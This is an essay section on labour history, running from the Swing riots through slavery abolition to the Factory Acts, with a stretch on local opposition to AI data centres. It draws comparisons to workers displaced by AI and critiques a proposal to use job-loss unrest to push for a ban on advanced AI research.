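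### Did the riots work?

Hobsbawm wrote that the labourers' wrecking "seems to have been the most effective of all", because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. An earlier version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), supports him. Voth and Caprettini counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. Parishes at an average distance from a Swing attack adopted 42% more of these machines than parishes that had suffered one, and had a third more patenting inventors over the following ten years.

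The main text of the 2020 article omits the delay results, and the evidence that the riots delayed adoption is weaker than the evidence for what caused them. Rioters chose their targets, so the places they attacked may have differed in other ways that slowed adoption, even after adjustments for earlier machinery and region. The most likely interpretation is still that the riots delayed adoption by some years.

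There is less evidence about the riots' effect on pay. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage during the riots, but they could easily break that promise once the crowds had gone home. At Tolpuddle in Dorset, labourers said that their masters had promised the district's usual rate and then cut their pay in steps to seven shillings a week. When they formed a union, the government transported six of them in 1834. The riots may have gained labourers more through politics, since they helped bring about the voting reform of 1832.

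### When governments changed sides

Carl Benedikt Frey argues in his 2019 book that rulers had long sided with workers against machines because they feared unrest. England banned the gig mill in 1551, and Elizabeth I is supposed to have refused a patent for the stocking frame because it would take work from poor knitters. In Frey's account, Britain's government changed sides in the eighteenth century, as merchants and manufacturers gained influence and it came to fear losing trade to rival nations more than riots at home. Parliament made destroying mills a capital crime in 1769, and in 1809 it repealed the old woollen laws, including the ban on gig mills. Frey considers this change an important reason Britain industrialised first, at the expense of workers whose trades disappeared.

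The laws did change in the way he describes, but the older ones achieved less than his argument suggests. Clothiers in the west of England used gig mills despite the ban, and the stocking frame spread until the knitters who became Luddites were themselves working on it. Some officials had still not changed sides by 1830. Norfolk magistrates urged farmers to stop using threshing machines, and a Kent court gave the first convicted machine-breakers only a few days in prison. That December the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to stop making such concessions.

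Threshing machines were slow to come back even after the army had restored order, but power looms spread. Lancashire weavers smashed more than 1,000 power looms in 1826, yet Britain had about 100,000 by 1833. The government backed the owners of both machines, so the size of the saving probably explains the difference. Giving up a thresher cost farmers little, because winter labour was cheap and they paid local taxes to support labourers without work, whereas a cotton manufacturer without power looms could not match his rivals' prices.

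### Data centres

The closest present-day parallel to machine breaking is local opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opponents mostly use planning rules and ballots, which are legal and much safer than breaking machines, but which also make the technology more expensive to install.

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who opposed it strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that in August 51% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good. Pew Research Center figures in Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) show that the share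 who called them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). They chose restrictions or bans in all but one. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centre development, and citizens had started more than half of the measures (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The issue was already heated in these places,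 and some of the questions were only advisory.

Fear of losing work to AI plays a small part in opposition to data centres. Half of the opponents in a follow-up Gallup survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Others mentioned traffic, pollution or higher bills, and most of the few remaining answers were worries about AI itself. In the Pew survey, 24% thought data centres were bad for local jobs. Building unions tend to favour them.

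Local opposition can delay data centres. By early 2025 Data Center Watch had counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed. A developer who has bought land loses money each month it waits, so opponents can also bargain for payments or cheaper power. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts.

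People who lose their jobs to AI gain little from any of this. Payments go to those who live near the site, and a company refused in one town can build in another, as Heathcoat did. It can still sell its AI to employers everywhere. A national ban on new data centres would be harder to avoid. It would slow AI down, but workers would get a share of the gains only if they could negotiate one in return for lifting the ban.

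### Building a ban on lost jobs

In *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*, Minotakis and Faras reject Nolan's concession that unions will not keep AI out. They argue that workers can contest both whether and how employers bring it in. But their main example is a strike at the Greek delivery platform Efood over how software managed the riders, which is stronger evidence that workers can change the terms on which employers use AI than that they can keep it out.

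Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go much further. They want a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI because they think the technology could destroy humanity, and they see unrest over lost jobs as a way to build the political pressure for one. They argue that warnings from safety experts reach few people, and that an AI accident may come too late or look like a fault that engineers can fix. Mass job losses would be harder to explain away, and unions could press for the ban in many countries at once.

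The plan depends on the losses coming quickly. If they came slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might have to back faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as income transfers and labour protections.

They consider the objection that it may be wrong to let people come to serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They answer that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, so allowing automation is less objectionable than allowing accidents. This defends letting automation happen better than it defends opposing help for its victims. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, and they accept that the balance would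 be delicate. They also admit that a movement could hardly rally workers against automation after helping to speed it up, and that keeping the two efforts apart might require secrecy.

The most damaging objection to the plan is that dangerous AI could arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will keep paying for research only if AI earns money in the workplace along the way, so job losses should come first. Yet they observe that businesses have been slow to adopt AI even though it can already do much knowledge work. If adoption continues to lag, laboratories could build dangerous systems while most people still have jobs.

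The Swing riots support one part of their case, since sudden job losses among people with few alternatives did produce unrest. But the labourers delayed mechanisation on individual farms, where each farmer could give up his machine at little cost. Governments would have to give up far more to stop AI research, and each would have reason to fear that others were continuing in secret.

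## Abolishing slavery

A weaver or thresher whose pay fell could leave, even if there was nowhere better to go. An enslaved worker had no legal right to leave, and owners also claimed the children of enslaved women. In the bargaining formula, force kept the enslaved worker's outside option close to zero, so the owner could take whatever the worker produced beyond the cost of their keep.

Enslaved people had no vote either, and could not legally organise or stop work. Yet Britain freed nearly 800,000 of them in the 1830s, and the United States had freed about 4 million by the end of 1865. In both countries the owners were rich, well connected and still making money from slavery when it ended.

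### The campaign against the slave trade

The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade assumed it was permanent. Many disapproved, but few did anything about it. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American War of Independence gave people a reason to act. British and American politicians had blamed each other for slavery during the dispute. After Britain lost, some in Britain began to ask what was wrong with their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue.

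In 1787 a small group in London, most of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, made the campaign his life's work. The society did not campaign against slavery itself, because many of its members expected slavery to decline once planters could no longer buy people from Africa.

The society's methods suited supporters who could not vote. It circulated a diagram of a slave ship, the *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into the hold. Campaigners in Manchester left copies of a petition at eleven places, including pubs and stationers. In a 1988 review of the research in The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis cites an estimate that two thirds of the town's eligible men signed. A boycott of sugar, the most profitable plantation crop, spread across classes and churches.

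Parliament did not yield, and the campaign stalled for years after the French Revolution frightened conservatives. In 1791 enslaved people revolted in French Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. They defeated the army Napoleon sent against them and founded independent Haiti in 1804. No other revolt in the Americas overthrew slavery across a whole colony. The Haitian revolt's influence on Britain is hard to judge. Planters could use it to associate abolition with bloodshed, but it also showed the danger of importing ever more captives, and it ruined Britain's main rival in sugar.

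The opportunity to end the slave trade came from a change of government unrelated to slavery. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, and the next ministry included long-standing opponents of the trade. Parliament banned it in 1807. Brown told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that this was one of the few things the short-lived government managed to do together.

### From the slave trade to slavery itself

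Slavery did not fade away as campaigners had hoped. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by about 25% in the newer sugar colonies and 11% in Jamaica, but planters kept the survivors at work. Abolitionists first asked for a register of slaves to expose smuggling, then for milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate freedom. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading campaigner, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery had ended within seventy years.

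The slaveholders had friends in the Tory governments of the 1820s and helped write the rules meant to restrain them. Rich people without plantations also hesitated to support abolition. They feared that if Parliament confiscated slaves, who were legal property, it might confiscate other kinds of property too.

Two events moved Parliament towards abolition. After Christmas 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica revolted under Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist preacher who had planned a strike for wages. Some 60,000 took part, according to EBSCO's *1833, Act on the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*. Troops and courts killed hundreds, but the revolt helped to persuade members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. The Reform Act of 1832, which the Swing riots had helped to bring about, then widened the franchise and brought in members much more open to abolition.

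In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation. One roll, nearly half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women. Signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one.

The revolt, the new Parliament and the petitions came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. But large petitions had been reaching Parliament since 1788, and enslaved people had already risen in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823. The main difference in 1833 was the new House of Commons. People without a vote had supplied most of the pressure for decades, but it took a change in who could vote to pass abolition into law.

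### Who received the money

The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, became law on 28 August and took effect a year later. King's Collections, a website of King's College London, sets out its three main provisions:

- Children under six became free at once.
- Everyone else became an "apprentice" for four to six years, working without pay for their former owner for three quarters of the working week. Owners had to pay them for the remaining quarter, and apprentices could use their savings to buy their freedom early.
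- The government paid the owners £20 million.

The compensation came to about £25 for each person freed, and to 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. The government borrowed £15 million of it and finished repaying the loan in 2015. Some owners still complained about how officials handled their claims, as papers in The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* show.

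The enslaved received no money and no land. The Act's preamble described freeing them as just, but it recognised only the owners' losses. It also referred to "securing the good conduct" of the people it freed. Apprenticeship in effect compensated the owners a second time, through the unpaid work of the formerly enslaved. It ended two years early, in 1838.

Brown attributes the payment to the importance the British elite placed on property. Parliament ended the right to own people but recognised the money that owners had invested in them. This made the Act easier for other property owners to accept.

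Freedom then improved the workers' outside option, and many refused to keep working under plantation discipline. Planters responded by bringing in indentured workers, bound by contract for a fixed number of years. Hundreds of thousands eventually came from India to Trinidad and Guiana. This improved the planters' own outside option and weakened the bargaining position the freed people had just gained.

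### Would markets have ended slavery?

The best-known argument that economics ended slavery comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that plantation profits had helped to finance Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that the sugar colonies declined after American independence. Their soil was worn out, they were heavily in debt, and they held their market only because tariffs kept out cheaper sugar. By then they were no longer useful to British capitalism, and Williams wrote that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

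Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Britain ended the slave trade when its slave system was at the height of its potential. Trade with the British West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The region's share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after 1807. Britain also controlled the seas and had captured fertile new colonies, so it could have come close to monopolising the slave trade. Davis accepts most of this but objects that Drescher never explains why so many people at the time thought the colonies were failing. He suspects they were judging by older islands such as Barbados, which had done worse than the newer colonies.

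David Eltis, another historian of the trade, added evidence from prices. Factory workers and their families were buying more sugar, coffee and cotton cloth, and slaves could produce the crops cheaply. British sugar consumption rose 80% between 1785 and 1805. The price of slaves stayed low in Africa but kept rising in the Americas, where it would have fallen if the industry had no future. Emancipation then raised the price of sugar in British shops by about half, which cost buyers some £21 million over seven years, slightly more than the compensation.

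Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave plantations were efficient businesses. Planters made field hands work at a punishing pace in closely supervised gangs, and output per person may have been as much as 50% higher than if the workers had been free. Critics rejected some of their other claims, including an estimate that owners took only about 10% of what enslaved people produced. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later put the share at about half. But most economic historians now accept that slavery was profitable for the owners.

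Machines would not soon have changed that. Mechanical cotton harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and many enslaved people did domestic or skilled work that was even harder to mechanise. Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it no longer paid.

A weaker version of Williams's argument still holds. By the late eighteenth century, British employers relied less on harsh vagrancy laws to make people work and more on wages that workers wanted to spend. Forced labour overseas came to look backward as well as cruel, even to people with little sympathy for workers at home. Davis thinks this helps explain why conservative politicians went along with abolition. Economic change probably made the campaign's ideas easier to accept, but it gave the planters no reason to give up slavery.

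### How easily abolition might not have happened

If profit would not have ended slavery, abolition depended on politics, and Brown told 80,000 Hours that the events leading to it were "very unlikely". In his view, most of the luck came at the beginning. Before the 1780s people had protested against particular practices, but there was no mass movement against slavery itself. He thinks that without the American war, planters in North America and the Caribbean would have united to resist any interference from London. Once a permanent lobby existed, it was much more likely to succeed eventually, because it was ready whenever the political balance shifted.

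The philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that moral progress is not automatic. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the unusual historical moment, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill gives too much credit to moral persuasion and too little to revolution, war and paying off slave owners. The objection is largely fair, although MacAskill does name enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery. Persuasion alone did not end slavery in Haiti or the American South, and in Britain abolition included £20 million in compensation to slave owners.

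Brown also claims, too strongly, that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti had ended slavery before Britain banned even the slave trade, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before the London society was founded. British naval and diplomatic pressure still did much to close the Atlantic trade to other countries. We cannot know whether slavery would have survived to the present without the London campaign, as Brown says of all such questions. He thinks it could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

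### The general strike in the American South

American slavery ended in the Civil War, which began in April 1861 after Southern states left the Union to protect slavery and formed the Confederacy. They planned to use slavery as a military advantage. One Alabama newspaper calculated that the South could send 600,000 white men to fight because enslaved people would keep the farms running.

The plan failed partly because many enslaved people left. On 24 May 1861 three men who had been put to work on Confederate fortifications escaped to Fortress Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. The commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, declared them "contraband of war" and set them to work for his own army. The federal government approved his decision within days. By 30 July about 900 people had reached the fort, and others fled to Union lines wherever the armies advanced.

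In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike. He estimated that about half a million people eventually took part, moving their labour from the planters to the Union. About 200,000 Black men became Union soldiers, and he believed their service decided the war. Those who had escaped kept bargaining. When General Nathaniel Banks tried to send freed people in Louisiana back to the plantations under semi-military rules, they resisted, and he had to offer better terms.

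Most enslaved people could not join in, because the army never came near them. Du Bois wrote that ten stayed for every one who escaped, though his own total for those who escaped implies about seven, since there were just under 4 million enslaved people in the South.

In *DuBois's "General Strike"*, the Civil War historian James Oakes accepts Du Bois's central claim but thinks he misjudged the North. Du Bois believed that the Union did not intend to free anyone until the fugitives forced it to. Oakes answers that antislavery politicians had predicted for decades that slaves would flee to an invading army. John Quincy Adams, a former president, had argued in the 1830s that the government could free slaves in a rebellion, and leading Republicans repeated his argument in 1861. On this view, the strike succeeded largely because it fitted a policy that the governing party already favoured.

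In both accounts, the fugitives and the army depended on each other. A person who ran away in peacetime risked capture and severe punishment. In wartime, the Union army was nearby and wanted workers, and hiring fugitives also weakened the Confederacy by depriving it of their labour. The Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 promised freedom in the rebel areas, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery across the country in December 1865.

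### What emancipation was worth

Farm output in the slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, largely because freed people chose to work less. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that emancipation still produced a large economic gain. They measure economic surplus, which is the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, including the uncompensated costs that enslaved people bore.

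Their calculation follows one average person, counting children as well as adults, from slavery to freedom. Under slavery this person's work was worth about $60 a year, of which about $30 went on their keep and the owner took the rest. In free farming it was worth about $40. Output therefore fell by $20. The cost of free work was also about $40, because in their model the wage just compensates a free worker for doing the job. If C is the yearly cost of enslavement to the person who endured it, then:

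**gain = (40 − 60) − (40 − C) = C − 60**

The result depends on C, which nobody can observe. Hornbeck and Logan's main estimate uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people want for accepting a small risk of death. If workers want an extra 150% of their annual income to accept an added 1% chance of dying that year, they value a life at 150 times annual income. At an income of $40, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. The gain is then $360 per person, or $1.44 billion for 4 million people, which was 35% of American GDP in 1860.

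| Measure of the cost of enslavement | Cost per person per year | Total yearly gain | Share of 1860 US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for gang labour after emancipation | $100 | $0.16 billion | 3.8% |
| The same, plus pay for the remaining hours | $180 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 times farm income | $280 | $0.88 billion | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 times farm income | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |
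| Value of life at 150 times average US income | $1,365 | $5.22 billion | 125% |

The first row covers only the brutal pace of work and leaves out violence, the sale of family members and the loss of control over one's life. Even so, it equals about seven years of technical progress at the rate of the time, and the 35% estimate equals about sixty years.

These figures are much less certain than the direction of the result. The value of a statistical life applies to small risks that people choose to take, not to a lifetime of enslavement. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the war. But on the main estimate, slavery would have broken even only if the average enslaved person had sold for about $5,600, and the actual average was between $430 and $750.

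The estimate also helps to explain why the market did not end slavery. An owner gained about $30 a year from enslaving a person, who lost far more, so both could have gained if the person had bought their freedom. Few enslaved people did, because they had little money, could not borrow against their future earnings and often had no legal way to buy themselves out.

The freed people received most of this gain as time and control over their own lives, which GDP does not count. Black women cut their hours of paid or field work by 40% to 55%, and Black men by 15% to 20%. Some of that time went to housework and childcare, and children who had worked in the fields could go to school.

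A newer estimate by Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) is that abolition raised GDP by 9.1%. In their model, freed workers leave farming and move north, where manufacturing and services expand. They find that the welfare of the enslaved rose about 1,200%, free workers lost 0.7% and slaveholders' profits disappeared. But Black Southerners did not move north in large numbers until the First World War, so much of the rise in output probably took half a century or more.

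### Freedom without land

Du Bois reported that the freed people were willing to work but wanted land, so that they could own what they produced. The government considered giving each family 40 acres. Hornbeck and Logan estimate that this would have had a one-time cost of about 15% of a year's GDP, assuming 1.2 million families and land at $13 an acre. General Sherman set aside coastal land for freed families in January 1865, but President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to its former owners.

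Most freed families therefore had to work for landowners, for wages or a share of the crop. During Reconstruction, the period after the war when the federal government enforced Black citizenship in the South, Black men voted and held office. For a few years, this gave freed families political power to counter their dependence on landowners. The historian Eric Foner writes that Du Bois thought the era tragic because it failed, not because anyone had attempted it.

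Federal troops stopped protecting the Reconstruction governments in 1877, and Southern states later took the vote from most Black men. They also passed laws that punished employers for recruiting one another's workers, which made it harder to leave for better pay. The Thirteenth Amendment allowed forced labour as punishment for crime, and Mississippi used the exception to run a profitable prison farm at Parchman, where guards made convicts pick cotton under threat of the whip. These measures were milder than slavery, but they again worsened workers' outside option.

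The United States paid almost no compensation to slaveholders outside the District of Columbia. Their families recovered anyway, because their children used marriage and social connections to regain their position. Refusing to pay slaveholders did not in itself give the people they had enslaved a share of the wealth.

### How far the precedent reaches

Abolition shows that people with almost no bargaining power can gain a great deal if others take up their cause. But the British public was unusually easy to win over. Brown points out that signing a petition required no sacrifice and made people feel virtuous, because slavery was an ocean away and the higher sugar prices came later. Workers displaced by AI would be asking for help from people who benefit from cheaper services and sometimes from shares they own. However, many of these potential allies might fear for their own jobs, and nearly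 all could vote.

The moral argument would also be harder to make. Most Britons already felt that owning a person was wrong, and the campaign made them face it. Few people think it is wrong to own software, so a claim on the profits from AI has to rest on something less widely agreed, such as fairness, need or the use of other people's work to train the systems.

Compensating slave owners made the 1833 Act easier to pass, but taxpayers paid for it and the owners kept much of their wealth in another form. Buying out the owners of AI companies at market value would work the same way. The public would gain control of the companies and their future profits, but the shareholders would already have been paid for those profits. Compensation was not always necessary, since Brazil ended slavery in 1888 without it.

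Enslaved people also had a source of power that workers facing advanced AI might lack, because everyone who fought over slavery wanted their labour. Planters needed them in the fields, the Union army needed them to dig and fight, and their refusals changed what General Banks could offer. When planters could use indentured workers instead, the freed people's position weakened, even though they were still legally free. A company whose AI could do the work would lose little if its staff walked out, and its rivals would have little reason to hire them.

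A ban on slavery is a different kind of demand from a share of income because, once the law recognises people as free, a court can enforce the ban without anyone having to pay those people each year. A share of the profits from AI would need regular payments, which each new government could cut. Even the rights won in 1865 shrank within a generation, after the federal government stopped enforcing them and most Black Southerners lost the vote.

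## Laws on child labour, hours and safety

British factory reformers compared mill work to slavery and borrowed the abolitionists' methods. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward who had campaigned for abolition, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* that children in the local mills were living in slavery. Mill workers formed short-time committees, which held mass meetings and petitioned Parliament for a ten-hour day. They wanted a law that covered every mill, because an owner who shortened the day alone would lose business to competitors.

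### Why owners would not go first

Suppose two mills sell the same yarn, and each makes £100 a week in profit when both run twelve hours a day. If one mill cuts its day to ten hours, it makes £70 and its rival, which picks up the lost orders, makes £115. If both cut, less yarn reaches the market, the price rises a little, and each makes £95. Whatever the rival does, the longer day pays better, so both owners stay at twelve hours. A law that binds both costs each owner £5 a week, while an owner who cut hours alone would lose £30.

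The owners' £5 covers only part of the cost of the shorter day. Buyers pay more for yarn, and workers on piece rates earn less each week unless the rates rise.

A ban on child labour also lowers the employer's fallback. In the first worked example, the fallback was $50 and the wage was $80. If $20 of that fallback came from being able to hire children instead, a ban would lower it to $30 and raise the wage to $90.

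The protection fails if some competitors escape the law. British owners warned that foreign mills would take their trade, and in 1837 the economist Nassau Senior calculated that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the day. He treated the cost of raw cotton as fixed, although a mill running fewer hours uses less of it. The industry kept growing after Parliament shortened the working day.

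### The Factory Acts of 1833 and 1847

In 1819, according to the economic historian Tuttle, Parliament set a minimum age of nine and a maximum working day of twelve hours for children in cotton mills, but appointed nobody to enforce these limits. In 1832 Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, proposed a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen. He chaired a committee that heard harrowing evidence from mill workers, though the reformers had selected and coached the witnesses. The manufacturers obtained a royal commission to hear their side.

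The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills. Children aged nine to twelve could work at most nine hours a day, and those aged thirteen to seventeen at most twelve. Adult workers had hoped that a ten-hour limit for the young would shorten everyone's day, since mills could not run without young workers. The government avoided this by letting mills employ two sets of children in relays, so they could keep adults at work as long as before.

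Four inspectors covered thousands of mills. They could enter a mill and prosecute its owner, but they often relied on a surgeon's guess at a child's age because England did not register births until 1837. Local magistrates, some of them mill owners, were reluctant to convict, and fines were small. An Act of 1844 tightened the relay rules, required owners to fence dangerous machinery and limited women to twelve hours.

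Most mill workers still could not vote, so the ten-hours movement needed allies in Parliament. Lord Ashley, later Earl of Shaftesbury, led the campaign there for more than a decade. John Fielden, one of the largest cotton manufacturers in the country, carried the final bill. In 1846 manufacturers had helped to repeal the Corn Laws, the tariffs that protected landowners' grain, and many landowners then voted for the ten-hours bill. A slump also weakened the opposition, because many mills were already working short hours.

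Some large manufacturers had a commercial reason to accept regulation. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act hurt small water-powered mills more than large steam-powered ones, because water mills needed long days to make up for time lost when streams ran low. Water mills also relied more on children, whose share of the workforce Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, puts at 50% to 200% higher than in steam mills.

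The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and young people to ten hours a day. Some owners again used relays to keep the men working longer, and in 1850 a court ruled this legal. Parliament then fixed the hours between which women and young people could work, but as a concession it lengthened their weekday to ten and a half hours. In practice, the fixed hours limited most men in the mills too.

### Did the Factory Acts reduce child labour?

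Figures that Tuttle takes from the factory inspectors' returns show a sudden fall and then a long rise in the share of cotton workers under thirteen:

| Year | Cotton workers under 13 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1835 | 13.4 |
| 1838 | 4.7 |
| 1847 | 5.8 |
| 1850 | 4.6 |
| 1856 | 6.5 |
| 1867 | 8.8 |
| 1869 | 10.4 |
| 1870 | 9.6 |

Nardinelli concluded that the Acts had a limited effect. He treated them as a tax on hiring children, and the tax was low because inspectors caught few offenders and fines were small. Steam power and the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed less labour, were reducing the need for children anyway. Parliament also exempted silk from most of the child-labour rules. Silk employed a higher proportion of children than any other textile industry, so the rules would have cost its employers the most.

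Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of the cotton workforce had already fallen significantly before the 1830s. Early mills hired mainly children because adults without factory experience were of little use there. As the industry grew, so did the supply of adults who had learned the work.

The blogger DBx (2024), in *Quotation of the Day*, treats the decline of child labour as a typical case of rising prosperity turning people against an old practice and leading them to change it themselves. The post quotes Tuttle and Simone Wegge, who date the peak in the number of working children to the 1830s and the first enforceable law to 1847. But paid inspectors began work after the 1833 Act, so the peak came at about the time enforcement started.

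The timing of the sharpest fall suggests that the law caused it. Nardinelli himself notes that inspectors did not begin to enforce the Act until after the factory census of 1835. By 1838 children's share had dropped by almost two thirds, and new machinery or rising family incomes could hardly have caused so fast a drop. Some of the recorded fall must be false, however, because families and owners now had a reason to lie about a child's age.

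You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, matched age certificates and school records from cotton mills to the 1851 census and found that the census missed about a third of the children in factories. They conclude that neither technological change nor the early Acts reduced children's factory work quickly or effectively, which counts against both Nardinelli's explanation and the reformers'.

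The rise after 1850 was legal, because the 1844 Act had let younger children work half-days if they also went to school for part of the day, and had lowered the minimum age to eight. The Acts probably did more to shorten children's working days and get them into school than to keep them out of the mills.

Nardinelli also saw child labour as a sensible decision by poor families. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, doubts that a model of free individual choice fits the decisions that sent young children into such workplaces. If a family had no other way to eat, its choice is evidence of how poor it was, but weak evidence of whether the work was good for the child.

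### Why workers came to support the laws

Many working families needed what their children earned, so it is not obvious that workers would want a ban. The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled the choice in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005). In their model, unskilled adults compete with children for work, so a ban raises adult wages but also removes children's earnings. A parent supports the ban if:

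**rise in the parent's wage > number of working children × each child's wage**

Suppose a ban on child labour would raise a father's weekly pay from 20 shillings to 25, and each working child earns 4. With one working child, the family gains 5 shillings and loses 4, so he supports the ban. With three, the family gains 5 but loses 12, so he opposes the ban.

Family size also depends on the law. Where children can work, unskilled parents have more of them and come to need their wages, so they oppose a ban. Where child labour is already banned, parents have fewer children, send them to school and want to keep the ban. Two otherwise similar countries can therefore end up with opposite laws, and each law will be stable.

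New technology can build support for a ban on child labour. If it raises the pay of skilled workers, schooling becomes a better investment and younger parents choose smaller families. Once enough of these parents have replaced the older generation, a majority supports the ban.

The model best fits Britain in the late nineteenth century, when birth rates fell and schooling spread. It is less useful for explaining the laws of 1833 and 1847, when families were still large and few workers could vote. Its main lesson is that a law lasts because people rearrange their lives around it and then have a reason to defend it.

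A poorly enforced ban can increase child labour. A Cato Institute research brief reports that children's wages fell relative to adults' after India's 1986 ban. Poor families seem to have made up the lost income by sending more children to work. Children aged ten to thirteen with a sibling under fourteen became about 5.6% more likely to work, relative to the average before the ban.

### Child labour in the United States

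American reformers first sought state laws. Whaples reports in a history of American child labour that by 1900, 24 states had a minimum age for factory work, but most of the South had none. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) describes how Southern resistance prevented uniform rules and pushed reformers towards a federal law. Without one, mills in states that had no limits could undercut mills in states that did. Congress passed a federal law in 1916 and another soon afterwards. Brewminate recounts that the Supreme Court struck down the first in 1918, after a North Carolina mill worker sued for the right to have his sons employed, and the second in 1922. A lasting federal ban came only with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938.

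Most of the decline in child labour in the United States had happened by 1930. The share of children aged ten to fifteen with a recorded occupation fell by over 75% between 1880 and 1930, according to Moehling (1999), *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*. She tested whether state laws caused the decline by comparing thirteen-year-olds with fourteen-year-olds. If a minimum age of fourteen worked, employment should have fallen more among thirteen-year-olds in the states that adopted it, but not in other states. She found almost no such difference and concluded that the laws explain very little of the decline.

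Moehling used samples of the census, which contain few children of a given age in any one state. In *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, Feigenbaum and Russo used complete census records from 1880 to 1930 and found that the laws had large effects. They made the most difference in big cities, among children of immigrants and among children whose parents worked in manufacturing. They had little effect in rural areas or on Black children.

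Other estimates are smaller. *Were School Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective and for Whom?* (2009) puts the reduction in child labour between 1900 and 1920 at 2% to 4%. For the following decades, Lleras-Muney's *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?* found that legally requiring one more year of school raised educational attainment by about 5%, with no effect for Black Americans. Feigenbaum and Russo's result is more persuasive for urban factories because it uses complete records, but the laws still reached only some working children.

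### The eight-hour day

American workers also turned to the law early. New Hampshire in 1847 and Pennsylvania in 1848 declared ten hours a legal day's work, but let employers and workers agree to longer hours. The Whaples survey of the American working week finds that these laws had little impact. Employers could make agreeing to longer hours a condition of the job, and they faced the same competition as before. After the Civil War, eight states passed eight-hour laws with the same flaw. Massachusetts passed the first enforceable ten-hour law in 1874, but it covered only women.

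Unions then called on workers to work only eight hours a day from 1 May 1886. Three days later, someone threw a bomb at police during a rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. The public turned against the organisers and the movement collapsed, though the strikes shortened the week for about 200,000 workers. In 1890 carpenters tried a more careful campaign backed by a strike fund, and nearly 100,000 workers won the eight-hour day.

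The most effective threat came in 1916, when rail workers said they would strike nationwide. Congress responded with the Adamson Act, which gave them a basic eight-hour day with extra pay for longer hours. During the First World War employers were short of workers, and the National War Labor Board almost always awarded an eight-hour day when asked to rule on hours.

| Year | Average weekly hours in US manufacturing |
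|---|---|
| 1830 | 69.1 |
| 1860 | 62.0 |
| 1880 | 60.7 |
| 1914 | 55.1 |
| 1919 | 50.8 |
| 1929 | 50.6 |
| 1934 | 34.4 |
| 1940 | 37.6 |

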